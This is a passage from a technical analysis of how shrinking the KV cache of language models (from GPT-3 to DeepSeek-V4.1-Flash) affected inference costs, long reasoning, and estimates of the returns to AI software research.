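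Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that inference often gives a better return than reinforcement learning, but disputes that the costs persist. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Sparse attention and cache compression contribute to the decline, along with smaller models, shorter reasoning and better chips.

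In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or a little over fivefold a year. If costs fell tenfold a year, a task that cost $50,000 when AI could first do it would cost $500 two years later.

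Ord and Epoch AI are partly describing different costs. A company that always uses the most capable model may keep paying more for each task, even while the cost of last year's capability falls. For a software intelligence explosion, the cost of a fixed capability matters most once AI systems are good enough to do the research, because it determines how many a developer can run. But Epoch AI's 5- to 10-fold rate includes gains from better chips, which a feedback loop on fixed hardware would not have. The rate may also be too high for research work, because distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks.

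Epoch AI also doubts Ord's 10,000-fold figure. Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts whose horizontal axes had no numbers. In a separate study at much smaller scale, one reinforcement learning method improved more than twice as fast with extra compute as a common alternative. If better methods doubled the slope Ord measured for reinforcement learning, multiplying its compute would improve performance as much as multiplying inference compute by the same factor. The 2.9-fold speed-up would then be equivalent to 2.9 times as much inference, instead of 1.7 times.

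## Whether smaller caches made long context and long reasoning possible

Smaller caches might have made long context and long reasoning possible, as well as making existing uses of language models cheaper. Many current models can read 100,000 tokens or more, and reasoning models may generate tens of thousands of tokens before they answer. Both need a long cache. The strong form of the claim is that neither would have been possible with the original multi-head attention, and the weak form is that both would have been possible but too expensive for most uses. If smaller caches were indispensable, everything that reasoning models have added is partly due to them.

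### How many long texts fit on a server

NVIDIA's DGX H100 server has eight H100 chips with a total of 640 gigabytes of memory. Suppose it runs a 70-billion-parameter version of the 80-layer reference model. The weights take up 140 gigabytes, which leaves 500 for caches. The table shows how many 100,000-token texts fit under each design, along with the speed and cost of decoding at $2 per chip-hour, assuming each step takes only as long as reading the weights and caches once.

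| Attention | Cache per text | Texts that fit | Tokens per second, all texts | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 262 GB | 1 | 67 | $67 |
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 33 GB | 15 | 640 | $7.00 |
| Latent | 9.2 GB | 54 | 2,270 | $2.00 |
| Multi-query | 4.1 GB | 122 | 5,110 | $0.90 |

*Real systems would be slower. The figures assume that the chips hold no duplicate copies of the cache.*

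Multi-head attention can handle one text of this length at a readable speed, so the strong claim fails on this hardware. But each token costs nearly ten times as much as with grouped-query attention and over 30 times as much as with latent attention. *Gossamer* (2026) describes the same memory limit for reasoning models that write long answers.

Shorter texts are much cheaper. At 10,000 tokens, 19 texts fit in memory with multi-head attention, and its cost falls to $5.60 per million tokens, compared with $0.70 for grouped-query attention. Many reasoning answers are shorter than 10,000 tokens. *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache* (2026) reports averages of 3,269 and 4,410 tokens for two small reasoning models on a set of competition mathematics problems. A company could probably have sold reasoning of that length without smaller caches, though at a higher price.

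If engineers split the attention heads across the eight chips, each chip has to store its own copy of the latent cache. The chips then have room for only six texts of 100,000 tokens, while grouped-query attention still fits 15.

### From multi-query to latent attention

Byrnes treats innovations that unlock long context as a separate category of algorithmic progress. He argues that the original transformer needed so much memory that utilisation would have fallen to almost zero beyond a fairly short text length. By his account, multi-query attention made longer texts practical in 2019 but lowered quality. Grouped-query and latent attention then recovered most of that quality while keeping memory use low. He considers the category very important but knows of no good estimate of its size.

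His point about utilisation holds for decoding. The server in the table would use about 0.3% of its peak arithmetic speed on the single text with multi-head attention, and about 3% with grouped-query attention.

However, the later steps did less to extend context than his account suggests. Both store more per token than multi-query attention in return for better quality. If memory had been the only obstacle to long context, multi-query attention would already have removed most of it in 2019, with a small loss in quality.

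### DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M1

The best-documented early case of long reasoning is DeepSeek's R1, a model with latent attention released in January 2025. It scored 79.8% on AIME, about the same as OpenAI's o1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3 and first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for correct answers and for following a set format. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, although it was not explicitly rewarded for length.

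DeepSeek limited answers to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training steps and then doubled the limit. The model's score and the length of its answers both jumped at that point, so the old limit had probably been holding the model back.

A small cache helped make this training practical. In each round, R1-Zero generated 8,192 answers on 512 H800 chips, which have about 41 terabytes of memory in total. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens and were all in progress at once, latent attention would need 5.8 terabytes of cache across DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers, and eight-group attention would need 20 terabytes. Multi-head attention with the model's 128 heads would need 327 terabytes, eight times the cluster's total memory.

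DeepSeek could still have generated the answers in smaller batches. All the training that turned the base model into R1, including R1-Zero, took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. If it had taken ten times as long, it would have used about half the chip-hours of DeepSeek-V3's final training run. That would have been a serious expense and would have slowed experiments, but a large AI company could have afforded it.

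MiniMax makes a more direct argument that efficient attention allows longer reasoning. Its M1 model has seven layers of linear attention for every layer of ordinary attention. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) calculates that M1 needs less than half as many FLOP as R1 to generate 64,000 tokens, and about a quarter as many to generate 100,000. M1 uses more parameters per token than R1 (45.9 billion versus 37 billion), so it needs more arithmetic for short answers and less only for long ones.

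M1's reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800 GPUs, which cost $534,700 to rent. MiniMax first limited answers to 40,000 tokens, then raised the limit in steps to 80,000.

| Test | 40,000-token version | 80,000-token version |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.3 | 86.0 |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | 62.3 | 65.0 |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 80.1 | 86.8 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 55.6 | 56.0 |
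| Retail customer service (TAU-bench) | 67.8 | 63.5 |

Most scores rose a little, but MiniMax also switched to harder training problems for the second phase, so longer answers may account for only part of the gain. The training run doesn't show a saving in compute either. It took three weeks on 512 chips, or about 258,000 chip-hours, 1.8 times as many as DeepSeek used for R1. The two runs are hard to compare because M1 had a higher limit on answer length, and MiniMax did not train an otherwise identical model with ordinary attention. MiniMax returned to full attention for its next model, M2.

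### Long reasoning with grouped-query attention

Other companies built strong reasoning models without latent or linear attention. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models use grouped-query attention over the whole text, according to *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026). The table compares reasoning models from 2025.

| Model | Attention | Limit on answer, in tokens | AIME 2024 |
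|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January | latent | 32,000 | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May update | latent | 64,000 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | grouped-query | 32,000 | 85.7 |
| MiniMax-M1 | mostly linear | 80,000 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled from R1 | grouped-query | 32,000 | 72.6 |

Qwen3-235B beat the original R1 with the same limit on answer length, and it almost matched M1 with less than half of M1's limit. DeepSeek's update to R1 raised its score by nearly 12 points without changing the type of attention. *MiniMax-M1* acknowledges that nearly all competitive reasoning models of the time still used traditional attention.

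Training can make a large difference even when the attention mechanism stays the same. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists two models that DeepSeek made from Qwen2.5-32B. The one trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 47.0% on AIME, and the one trained on R1's answers scored 72.6%.

These results show that long reasoning doesn't require latent or linear attention. They leave open whether multi-head attention would have been enough, because grouped-query attention already shrinks the cache several-fold. OpenAI has not published the architecture of o1, the first reasoning model, so we don't know whether it used multi-head attention.

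The timing shows that small caches were not sufficient for long reasoning. Shazeer proposed multi-query attention in 2019, nearly five years before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes models that combined grouped-query attention with two methods for extending context, but these models were not reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3's base model had latent attention but scored only 15.6% on AIME before reinforcement learning.

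Reinforcement learning on long answers also ran into two problems that a smaller cache would not have solved. In MiniMax's early runs, the programs for training and for generating text gave different probabilities for the same tokens, and rewards stopped rising until the team used higher precision in the output layer. Later, the ends of long answers turned into garbled text because wrong answers had grown longer faster than right ones, so the training penalised the last part of long answers too heavily. The team fixed this by stopping repetitive answers early and changing how it weighted and limited the updates.

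### What else long texts required

A model also has to handle longer distances between tokens than those in its training texts. In models that encode position by rotation, some pairs of numbers in each query and key turn quickly as the distance between two tokens grows, and others turn slowly. If a pair takes 100,000 tokens to complete a turn, training on texts of 32,768 tokens covers only about a third of the circle. In a text of 131,072 tokens, the pair also reaches angles that did not occur in training, and attention can go wrong.

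To extend the text length fourfold, YaRN, a method from 2023, makes the slow pairs turn a quarter as fast, so that they stay within the range covered in training. It leaves the fast pairs alone, because they have already covered the whole circle many times and the model uses them to tell neighbouring tokens apart. It slows the pairs in between by less. YaRN also increases the attention scores, by about 30% in this case, to keep the attention weights from spreading too thinly over the extra tokens. The model then needs little or no further training to read longer texts.

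*Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) gives Qwen3-8B's context as 32,768 tokens, or 131,072 with YaRN. Memory did not limit the model to 32,768 tokens, because with its grouped-query attention, even a cache of 131,072 tokens takes 19 gigabytes, which fits easily on one H100.

The extension is imperfect. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter model with YaRN scored 98.4 on the shortest texts of a long-context test and 85.6 on the longest. Its average score fell from 93.7 to 91.0 when reasoning was switched on. Long context and long reasoning are therefore partly separate abilities, even though both use the cache.

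Engineers can also split a text across chips, which is the main reason that a large cache makes long texts expensive instead of impossible. During decode, each chip holds the keys and values for part of the text and compares the new query with its own share. It then produces the three totals that FlashAttention uses: the largest score m_c, the sum of exponentials ℓ_c and the weighted sum of values o_c. If *m* is the largest of the m_c, the combined output is

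Σ_c e^(m_c − m) o_c / Σ_c e^(m_c − m) ℓ_c

This method gives exact results, and if each value has 128 numbers, each chip sends only 130 numbers per head, however long the text is. Two DGX H100 servers could hold four of the 262-gigabyte caches if the servers shared one copy of the weights. The method also avoids duplicating latent caches, because each chip stores the cache for different tokens.

Chips with more memory helped too. NVIDIA's first A100s had 40 gigabytes each, so an eight-chip server could not have held even one of these multi-head caches alongside the weights. A server with eight B300s, at 288 gigabytes each, could hold the weights and eight of these caches.

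Pretraining on long texts does not require a growing cache, but at 100,000 tokens a standard attention program would need 20 gigabytes to store the table of scores for one head. FlashAttention removed the need to store this table, regardless of cache size.

### How large the gain from reasoning was

If smaller caches deserve some credit for reasoning models, how much they deserve depends on how far those models improved on non-reasoning ones. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) estimates the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much training compute a non-reasoning model would need to match a reasoning model's score. It bases the estimate on a curve fitted to the training compute and test scores of OpenAI's GPT models.

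For o1 and its likely predecessor GPT-4o, the gain was about 9-fold on GPQA-Diamond. Across several pairs of models and three science and mathematics benchmarks, the central estimate was about 10-fold, with a range of 1 to 100. Epoch AI thinks this is plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer, at least on these tests.

Epoch AI then used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking, to separate the effect of training from that of longer answers. Each accounted for roughly half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, or about 3.2-fold if the total is 10-fold. The split is uncertain because Claude 3.7 Sonnet produces two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking, so some of the apparent training gain comes from longer answers. Extended thinking multiplies the number of tokens by another 10 to 20.

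The total is also rough, because Epoch AI had few models to work with and had to guess which ones shared a base model. It ignored other algorithmic progress, which could make the estimate too low. The gain is uneven too. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, and the largest gains tend to be on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

More recent data also suggest that reasoning has a large effect. Epoch AI reports that since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. But reasoning models also benefited from new data and more compute, so the difference is not all due to reasoning.

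### Sharing the credit

Two innovations can each depend on the other for their value, as they do when Qwen3-8B runs on a single H100. After loading the weights, the chip has about 64 gigabytes of memory left. With multi-head attention, a cache of 131,072 tokens would need 77 gigabytes and would not fit. Grouped-query attention makes the cache small enough, but the model can't use the whole text reliably without YaRN. The extension from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens therefore requires both.

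The same problem affects the gain from reasoning. The table starts from an assumed 10-fold gain from reinforcement learning and smaller caches together. It shows what each would give alone if long reasoning were impossible without smaller caches, and if it were only more expensive.

| Innovations present | Gain if impossible without small caches | Gain if only more expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
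| Smaller caches only | 1 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 1 | 4 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

In the middle column, removing either innovation loses the full factor of 10. A forecaster who credited each with 10 and multiplied would get 100, although the actual gain is 10. Adding the innovations in order of discovery doesn't help much, because all the credit goes to whichever came last, which here is reinforcement learning, and none goes to smaller caches.

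The Shapley value, from game theory, averages an innovation's contribution over every order in which the innovations could have arrived. On a logarithmic scale, it gives each innovation half the credit in the middle column, or a factor of √10 ≈ 3.2. If five innovations were all indispensable, each would get a factor of 10^(1/5) ≈ 1.6.

The right-hand column is more realistic. The 4 comes from a rough calculation. It assumes that longer answers contributed a 3.2-fold gain by using 15 times as many tokens, and that multi-head attention would have made each token eight times as expensive, as in the example with 10,000-token texts. The same budget would then have covered only 1.9 times as many tokens. If the gain rises as a fixed power of the number of tokens, longer answers would have contributed about a 1.3-fold gain, and the total would have been about 4 instead of 10.

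Removing smaller caches then reduces the gain by a factor of 2.5, while removing reinforcement learning still reduces it by a factor of 10. The Shapley values are √2.5 ≈ 1.6 for smaller caches and √40 ≈ 6.3 for reinforcement learning. The calculation assumes a fixed inference budget. A developer willing to spend eight times as much could have had the full gain without smaller caches, so for that developer they would have saved money but added no capability.

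### An experiment to separate the causes

To measure these values, researchers could train models of the same size that differ only in whether they use multi-head, grouped-query or latent attention. They would extend each model's context with YaRN and compare versions with and without reinforcement learning. They would need to do this twice, once with the same number of generated tokens for each design and once with the same number of chip-hours.

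If the multi-head model learned to reason equally well with the same number of tokens but fell behind with the same chip-hours, smaller caches would have helped only by reducing the chip-hours needed per token. If it fell behind even with the same number of tokens, the type of attention would also affect how well models learn to reason. If the strong claim is right, the multi-head model would gain almost nothing at any realistic budget.

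A cheaper version of the experiment would use a single grouped-query model. Researchers could store a separate copy of the shared keys and values for every head, which would leave the model's answers the same, apart from rounding, but require as much memory and bandwidth as multi-head attention. Running reinforcement learning with and without the copies, for the same number of chip-hours, would separate the benefit of the smaller cache from any difference in quality between the two kinds of attention.

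The closest existing test is by Łańcucki, Staniszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Hyper-Scaling with KV Cache Compression*. They took reasoning models that already had grouped-query attention and trained them for about 1,000 steps to delete most of their cached tokens. The model marks a token for deletion but keeps it for another 256 tokens, so that later tokens can absorb its information. This shrinks the cache eightfold, which lets the model reason for longer or make more attempts.

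With a smaller cache but the same total cache reads, a 32-billion-parameter model gained an average of 9.1 points on AIME, 7.6 on GPQA-Diamond and 9.6 on LiveCodeBench. This is good evidence that smaller caches can raise scores without increasing cache reads. The LiveCodeBench scoring is generous, because it counts a problem as solved if any attempt passes the tests. Cache reads are also only a proxy for running time. When the models generated 256 answers at once, cache reads took over 90% of the time for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and over 80% for a 7-billion-parameter one, but their share would be smaller with fewer answers.

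Łańcucki and colleagues compressed models that had already learned to reason, so their experiment can't show whether models with larger caches could have learned to reason. Compression can also change how long a model reasons. *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache* tested another deletion method, set to keep a quarter of the cache, and found that one model's answers became 39% longer and another's 79% longer. A fourfold saving per token would then be only a 2.9-fold or 2.2-fold saving per answer, so a fair experiment would have to compare the resources used per solved problem.

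## Whether successive cache reductions show ideas running out

The KV cache shrank from about 4.7 megabytes per token in GPT-3 (2020) to 890 bytes in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026), a factor of more than 5,000. A feedback loop could keep benefiting from such reductions only if further ones do not become too hard to find. The cache is an attractive test case because its size can be calculated from a model's published dimensions.

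### What fishing-out predicts

Fishing-out means that each further improvement costs more research effort because researchers found the easy ones first. The usual test comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, who split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

If ideas get harder to find, research productivity falls. The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the computer chip. Doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A graph of chip density alone would not show this, because the industry kept doubling density by hiring more researchers.

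The pace of cache reductions depends on the number of researchers as well as on how hard ideas are to find. Suppose the first halving of cache size takes 10 researcher-years, the second 20 and the third 40. If the field grows from 10 researchers to 20 and then 40, each halving takes one year, and progress looks steady although ideas are getting harder to find. Now suppose every halving takes 10 researcher-years, but the field shrinks from 10 researchers to five and then two. The halvings then take one, two and five years, even though ideas are no harder to find.

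To test whether ideas are running out, we need to compare the proportional gain from each cache reduction with the research effort behind it. Bytes saved are a poor measure because they shrink as the cache does, whatever happens to research. Halving a cache of 4.7 megabytes saves about 2.4 megabytes, while halving one of 3.2 kilobytes saves 1.6 kilobytes. Gains per paper are also a poor measure, since one paper may contain a single idea and another four.

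### Cache sizes from 2020 to 2026

Published cache sizes are not always reliable. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 128,000 tokens of text, *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) gives about 80 gigabytes and *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) gives 42.9. The 42.9-gigabyte figure follows from eight key-value heads in each of 80 layers. With 64 heads per layer, the cache would take 344 gigabytes, so the 80-gigabyte figure fits neither design.

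The table's figures are therefore calculated from each model's dimensions, at 16 bits per number for every model. GPT-3, for example, has 96 layers of 96 heads, with keys and values of 128 numbers, which gives 2 × 96 × 96 × 128 × 2 = 4,718,592 bytes. PaLM, a Google model from 2022, has 118 layers, each storing one shared key and one shared value of 256 numbers. The result for DeepSeek-V2 agrees with the one Singh (2026) gives in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*. The result for Llama 2 70B agrees with Singh's figure for Llama 3 70B, which has the same attention dimensions.

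| Model | Release | Numbers stored per layer | Bytes stored per token | Cache read per new token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 24,576 | 4,718,592 | 618 GB |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 512 | 120,832 | 15.8 GB |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 2,048 | 327,680 | 42.9 GB |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 576 | 69,120 | 9.1 GB |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 576 | 70,272 | 9.2 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | September 2025 | 704 | 85,888 | 2.2 GB |
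| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 81 | 9,848 | 0.32 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 80 | 6,880 | 0.21 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 40 | 3,200 | 0.13 GB |

*The last column assumes a text of 131,072 tokens, far longer than the first three models could handle. From V3.2 on, the figures include the indexer's keys. Numbers per layer are averages for the V4 models.*

The GPT-3 figure is an upper estimate. Half of the model's layers attended only to nearby tokens, so a program could have discarded the older entries in those layers.

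The 16-bit rule makes a large difference for V4.1-Flash. The model has four caches for the whole text. Three of them hold one entry for every two tokens and the fourth holds one for every token, so together they hold 2.5 entries per token. Each entry has 512 numbers for attention and 128 for the indexer. That makes 1,600 numbers per token, which take 3,200 bytes at 16 bits. In the 4-bit formats that DeepSeek uses, the same numbers take 890 bytes, including their scale factors. DeepSeek advertises a 437-fold reduction from its first model, whose cache took 389,120 bytes per token at 16 bits. Of this, a factor of 122 comes from the design and a factor of 3.6 from the number format.

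| Step | Months | Change in storage | Yearly rate | Change in reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to PaLM | 23 | 39 times smaller | 6.8 | 39 times less |
| PaLM to Llama 2 70B | 15 | 2.7 times larger | growth of 2.2 | 2.7 times more |
| Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V2 | 10 | 4.7 times smaller | 6.5 | 4.7 times less |
| DeepSeek-V2 to V3.2 | 16 | 1.2 times larger | growth of 1.2 | 4.1 times less |
| V3.2 to V4-Flash | 7 | 12 times smaller | 76 | 10 times less |
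| V4-Flash to V4.1-Flash | 5 | 2.2 times smaller | 6.3 | 1.7 times less |

The yearly rates are erratic because they depend on when companies released models. The 76-fold rate comes from a single seven-month step that no one has repeated.

From DeepSeek-V2 to V3.2, the indexer's keys added about a quarter to the cache, but the amount the model reads for each new token fell fourfold. Measured by storage alone, this change would look like a step backwards. Other companies have made the same trade. Raschka lists 14 models with variants of DeepSeek's sparse attention, including Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. By the estimate in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, one of them, GLM-5.4 from November 2026, still stores about 95 kilobytes per token, more than DeepSeek-V2 did in 2024.

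The last four rows of the first table also come from one company. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B appeared two months after DeepSeek-V2 and used 7.5 times as much cache per token, according to Singh's figures. The table is closer to a record of the smallest published caches than to an average. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the dimensions of their current models.

### How the starting point changes the verdict

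| Starting model | Reduction to V4.1-Flash | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 1,475-fold | 3.2 |
| PaLM (2022) | 38-fold | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 102-fold | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2 (2024) | 22-fold | 3.7 |

Starting from Llama 2 gives almost twice the yearly rate of cache reduction that starting from PaLM does, although PaLM is the older model. PaLM's cache was already 2.7 times smaller than Llama 2's because all its heads shared one set of keys and values. Meta used eight sets in Llama 2, which Ainslie and colleagues had found to give better quality than one while being modestly slower.

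DeepSeek-V2 then reduced the cache to 57% of PaLM's, but only because it had 60 layers instead of 118. It stored slightly more per layer, 576 numbers against PaLM's 512. Between 2022 and 2024, designers improved quality but not bytes per layer, and the size of the quality gain is uncertain. In DeepSeek's own tests for V2, as Raschka describes them, grouped-query attention did worse than multi-head attention and latent attention did better, but Zadouri and colleagues found only small differences between the three.

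The first step in the table, the 39-fold cut between GPT-3 and PaLM, is even harder to read as a discovery, because it required no new idea about attention. PaLM used multi-query attention, which Shazeer had proposed in 2019, before GPT-3 came out. A model of GPT-3's shape with multi-query attention would have stored 49,152 bytes per token, less than DeepSeek-V3 stored in 2024. OpenAI had little reason to use it, because GPT-3's context was limited to 2,048 tokens, so the cache took up at most 9.7 gigabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the weights.

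The measured rate also depends on the end point. The smallest cache in the table fell 22-fold in the 14 months after July 2025. A forecaster working in July 2025 could reasonably have concluded that the ideas had run out, because Kimi K2's cache was only 1.7 times smaller than PaLM's had been 39 months earlier, a rate of 1.18-fold a year.

Even then, some of the ideas were not new. DeepSeek says a 2024 method called YOCO inspired how V4.1-Flash fills the caches of its upper layers, and cites work from the same year on sharing caches between layers. The table shows when large models adopted an idea, which can be two or three years after someone had it.

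### One-off cuts or new dimensions

DeepSeek describes three ways to shrink a cache: making each entry smaller, having each entry cover more tokens, and having fewer layers keep their own cache. Using a lower-precision number format is a fourth. The savings multiply, so the reduction from GPT-3 to V4.1-Flash is the product of four factors.

| Dimension | GPT-3 | V4.1-Flash | Reduction | Room left |
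|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per entry | 24,576 | 640 | 38 | unclear; PaLM had 512 |
| Separate caches | 96 | 4 | 24 | 4, if all layers share one |
| Entries per token in each cache | 1 | 0.625 on average | 1.6 | no fixed limit, but detail is lost |
| Bits per number, with scale factors | 16 | 4.45 | 3.6 | 4.45, at one bit |

On a pessimistic reading, the cache reductions so far are one-off cuts that leave little room for more. Cache entries have not become smaller since 2022. Sharing one cache among all layers and storing each number in one bit would together shrink the cache by another factor of 18. That is about four halvings, compared with more than 12 halvings so far, and quality would probably suffer well before the cache became that small. Singh reports that errors grow faster below 4 bits with simple methods, although KVQuant, which uses a more careful method, reached 3 bits with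 a perplexity increase of less than 0.1.

Memory management is a clear example of a one-off cut. Early serving programs wasted 60–80% of cache memory because they reserved enough for the longest answer a user might need. Paging, which allocates memory in small blocks as the text grows, reduced the waste to under 4% without changing the number of bytes cached per token. By Singh's figures, this multiplied usable memory by between 2.4 and 4.8, and eliminating the remaining waste would add at most another 4%.

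The optimistic reading is that researchers keep finding new dimensions along which to shrink the cache when an old one is used up. They first shared keys and values between heads, then merged tokens, then shared caches between layers and trained models to tolerate 4-bit storage. A forecaster in 2022 who looked only at entry size would have thought PaLM left little room for improvement and missed almost all of the later 38-fold reduction.

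V4.1-Flash also includes a saving outside the four dimensions. When users return to a long conversation, DeepSeek loads the old cache from disk instead of repeating the prefill. For V4, nearly half of what it kept on disk was the uncompressed entries for the most recent tokens. With V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek no longer saves those entries to disk, which halves the disk space on top of the fourfold reduction in the main cache. If the entries are missing from memory, the chips rebuild them approximately by processing the last 128 tokens again. An exact rebuild would require 128 tokens for every layer.

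The dimensions are not independent, however. V4 merged at least four tokens into each entry, while V4.1-Flash merges only two or none. DeepSeek compressed less along one dimension and more along another, much as Meta had used less sharing than PaLM. A forecaster who multiplies the largest cuts made in each dimension would be assuming a cache that nobody has shown to work.

Both readings are compatible with fishing-out. Researchers might keep finding new dimensions, each requiring ten times as much research effort as the last. Or they might have nearly exhausted the known ones after very little effort, in which case progress would stop because it had reached a limit, rather than because ideas had gradually come to require more effort.

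### Lower limits on the cache

Haris and Onak (2025) prove in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers* that, without assumptions about the text, the memory for attention must grow in proportion to *n* × *d*, where *n* is the number of tokens and *d* is the length of a key.

The proof uses attention to store an arbitrary table of zeros and ones with *n* rows and *d* columns. Each row is the value of one token, and the tokens' keys are almost at right angles to one another. A long query in the direction of one key makes softmax put nearly all the weight on that token, so the output reveals its row. Anyone with the cache can look up any entry in the table this way. By a standard theorem, any message that allows such lookups, including the cache, must have a length proportional to the size of the table.

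The result holds even for methods that are right only 90% of the time, and then only to within a fixed percentage. It also holds if each query needs only a few tokens, because those tokens can't be identified in advance. The theorem makes an exception only for very short keys. The precise limit is proportional to *d* × min(*n*, e^d), so with keys of 10 numbers it stops growing at about 22,000 tokens. With keys of 128 numbers, no real text is long enough to reach that point.

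Haris and Onak prove a related limit on time. In the worst case, a method that chooses which scores to compute before processing the text needs time proportional to *n* × *d* for the last token. To read less, a model must process the content first, as DeepSeek's indexer does. In V3.2, scanning the indexer's keys accounts for 93% of the remaining cache reads at 131,072 tokens.

These limits apply only to a given attention calculation. Multi-query attention, latent attention and shared layers change the calculation, and the theorem does not rule out a model that learns to work with fewer numbers. It also covers only the worst case, in which the values are random. *The risk of KV cache compression* (2026) studies the smallest possible error for a cache of a given size when future queries are unknown, and finds that even partial knowledge of the queries allows a smaller error.

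A model computes its keys and values from the tokens, so they aren't arbitrary vectors. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* uses this to argue that a limit on compressing each vector separately need not apply to the whole sequence. The limit for the whole sequence could be much lower. DeepSeek-V4's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits, or roughly two bytes, are enough to identify any one of them, while V4.1-Flash stores over 400 times as much per token.

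A cache of two bytes per token would hold only the text itself, so the chip would have to repeat the whole prefill for every new token. The practical limit therefore depends on how much extra arithmetic a developer will accept to save memory. Even at two bytes per token, the cache grows with the length of the text, so the fixed-size memory of linear attention can't hold all of an arbitrarily long text.

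### Why the series gives no estimate of r

Estimating r, the returns to research, requires counting the doublings in both efficiency and cumulative research effort. The cache series gives a rough count of the first but not the second. Measured from GPT-3, the cache halved 1.7 times a year, so r would be 1.7 if cumulative research effort on caches doubled every year and 0.8 if it quadrupled. Measured from PaLM, the two values are 1.2 and 0.6. The cache series is therefore consistent with an r well above 1 or well below it.

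No one has published an estimate of the research effort spent on attention. Forecasters who estimate research effort on language models use counts of papers across the field, or the staff and computing budgets of whole companies, and neither separates out work on attention. Author lists don't help much either, because some reports cover much more than the cache. Shazeer wrote the paper on multi-query attention alone, but DeepSeek's report on V4.1-Flash also covers the model's training data, image processing, optimiser and agent training.

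Experiments have grown from Shazeer's test models, with 211 million parameters, to those of Lai and colleagues, with 109 billion. This might be a sign of fishing-out, if small improvements now take large experiments to detect. But models have also grown for other reasons, and a developer about to spend millions on a training run will want a larger test of any idea, however easy it was to find. Research effort also includes failures, such as the linear-attention hybrid that MiniMax tried to improve and then abandoned, and companies rarely report failures.

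Shrinking the cache also speeds up decoding less than it used to, because reading the weights takes up more of each decode step as caches get smaller. If V4.1-Flash stored its 552 billion main parameters in 4 bits, they would take up 276 gigabytes. Cache reads would equal weight reads at about 30 users with 131,072-token texts if the model used DeepSeek-V2's cache, but at about 2,200 with its own. Researchers might therefore turn to other problems, and progress on caches would slow even if they still had ideas for shrinking them. For now, the cost of storing and moving the caches of long-running agents gives DeepSeek another reason to continue.

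Quality is the hardest confound to remove. Every model in the series had different training data, and Singh complains that papers on cache compression measure quality on incompatible scales. Baselines also vary. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) compares each model with a multi-head version of itself, and finds a 57-fold saving for DeepSeek-V3 and an 8-fold saving for Llama 3 70B. But DeepSeek-V3's cache per layer is only 3.6 times smaller than Llama's. The rest of the difference arises because DeepSeek-V3 has twice as many heads, which doubles its baseline but would hardly be practical with multi-head attention.

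A sound test would use the same model size, number of layers, training data, training compute, number format, text length and chip for every design. Each new design would have to match full attention on loss and on finding information in long texts. The test would measure chip time as well as memory use, because some designs, such as latent attention, save memory by doing more arithmetic.

Researchers would then have to record all the effort behind each improvement, including failed attempts and the compute for experiments. They could do this by giving teams of people or AI agents the best current design and progressively larger budgets to improve it. Starting from an old design would not work, since the teams could look up improvements already found. Suppose 100 units of effort had gone into the problem before the test began. If the next three halvings of chip time took 100, 200 and 400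 units, cumulative effort would double each time and r would be 1. If they took 50, 75 and 112, r would be about 1.7.

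## How the gains change estimates of the returns to software research

No one has measured r for attention research alone, so a forecaster has to start from estimates of r for AI software as a whole and decide what the attention savings add to them. Most estimates divide one growth rate by another:

r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

The rates are logarithmic, so something that triples every year grows at ln 3, or about 1.1. The formula holds when both rates are constant.

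### How published estimates treat running costs

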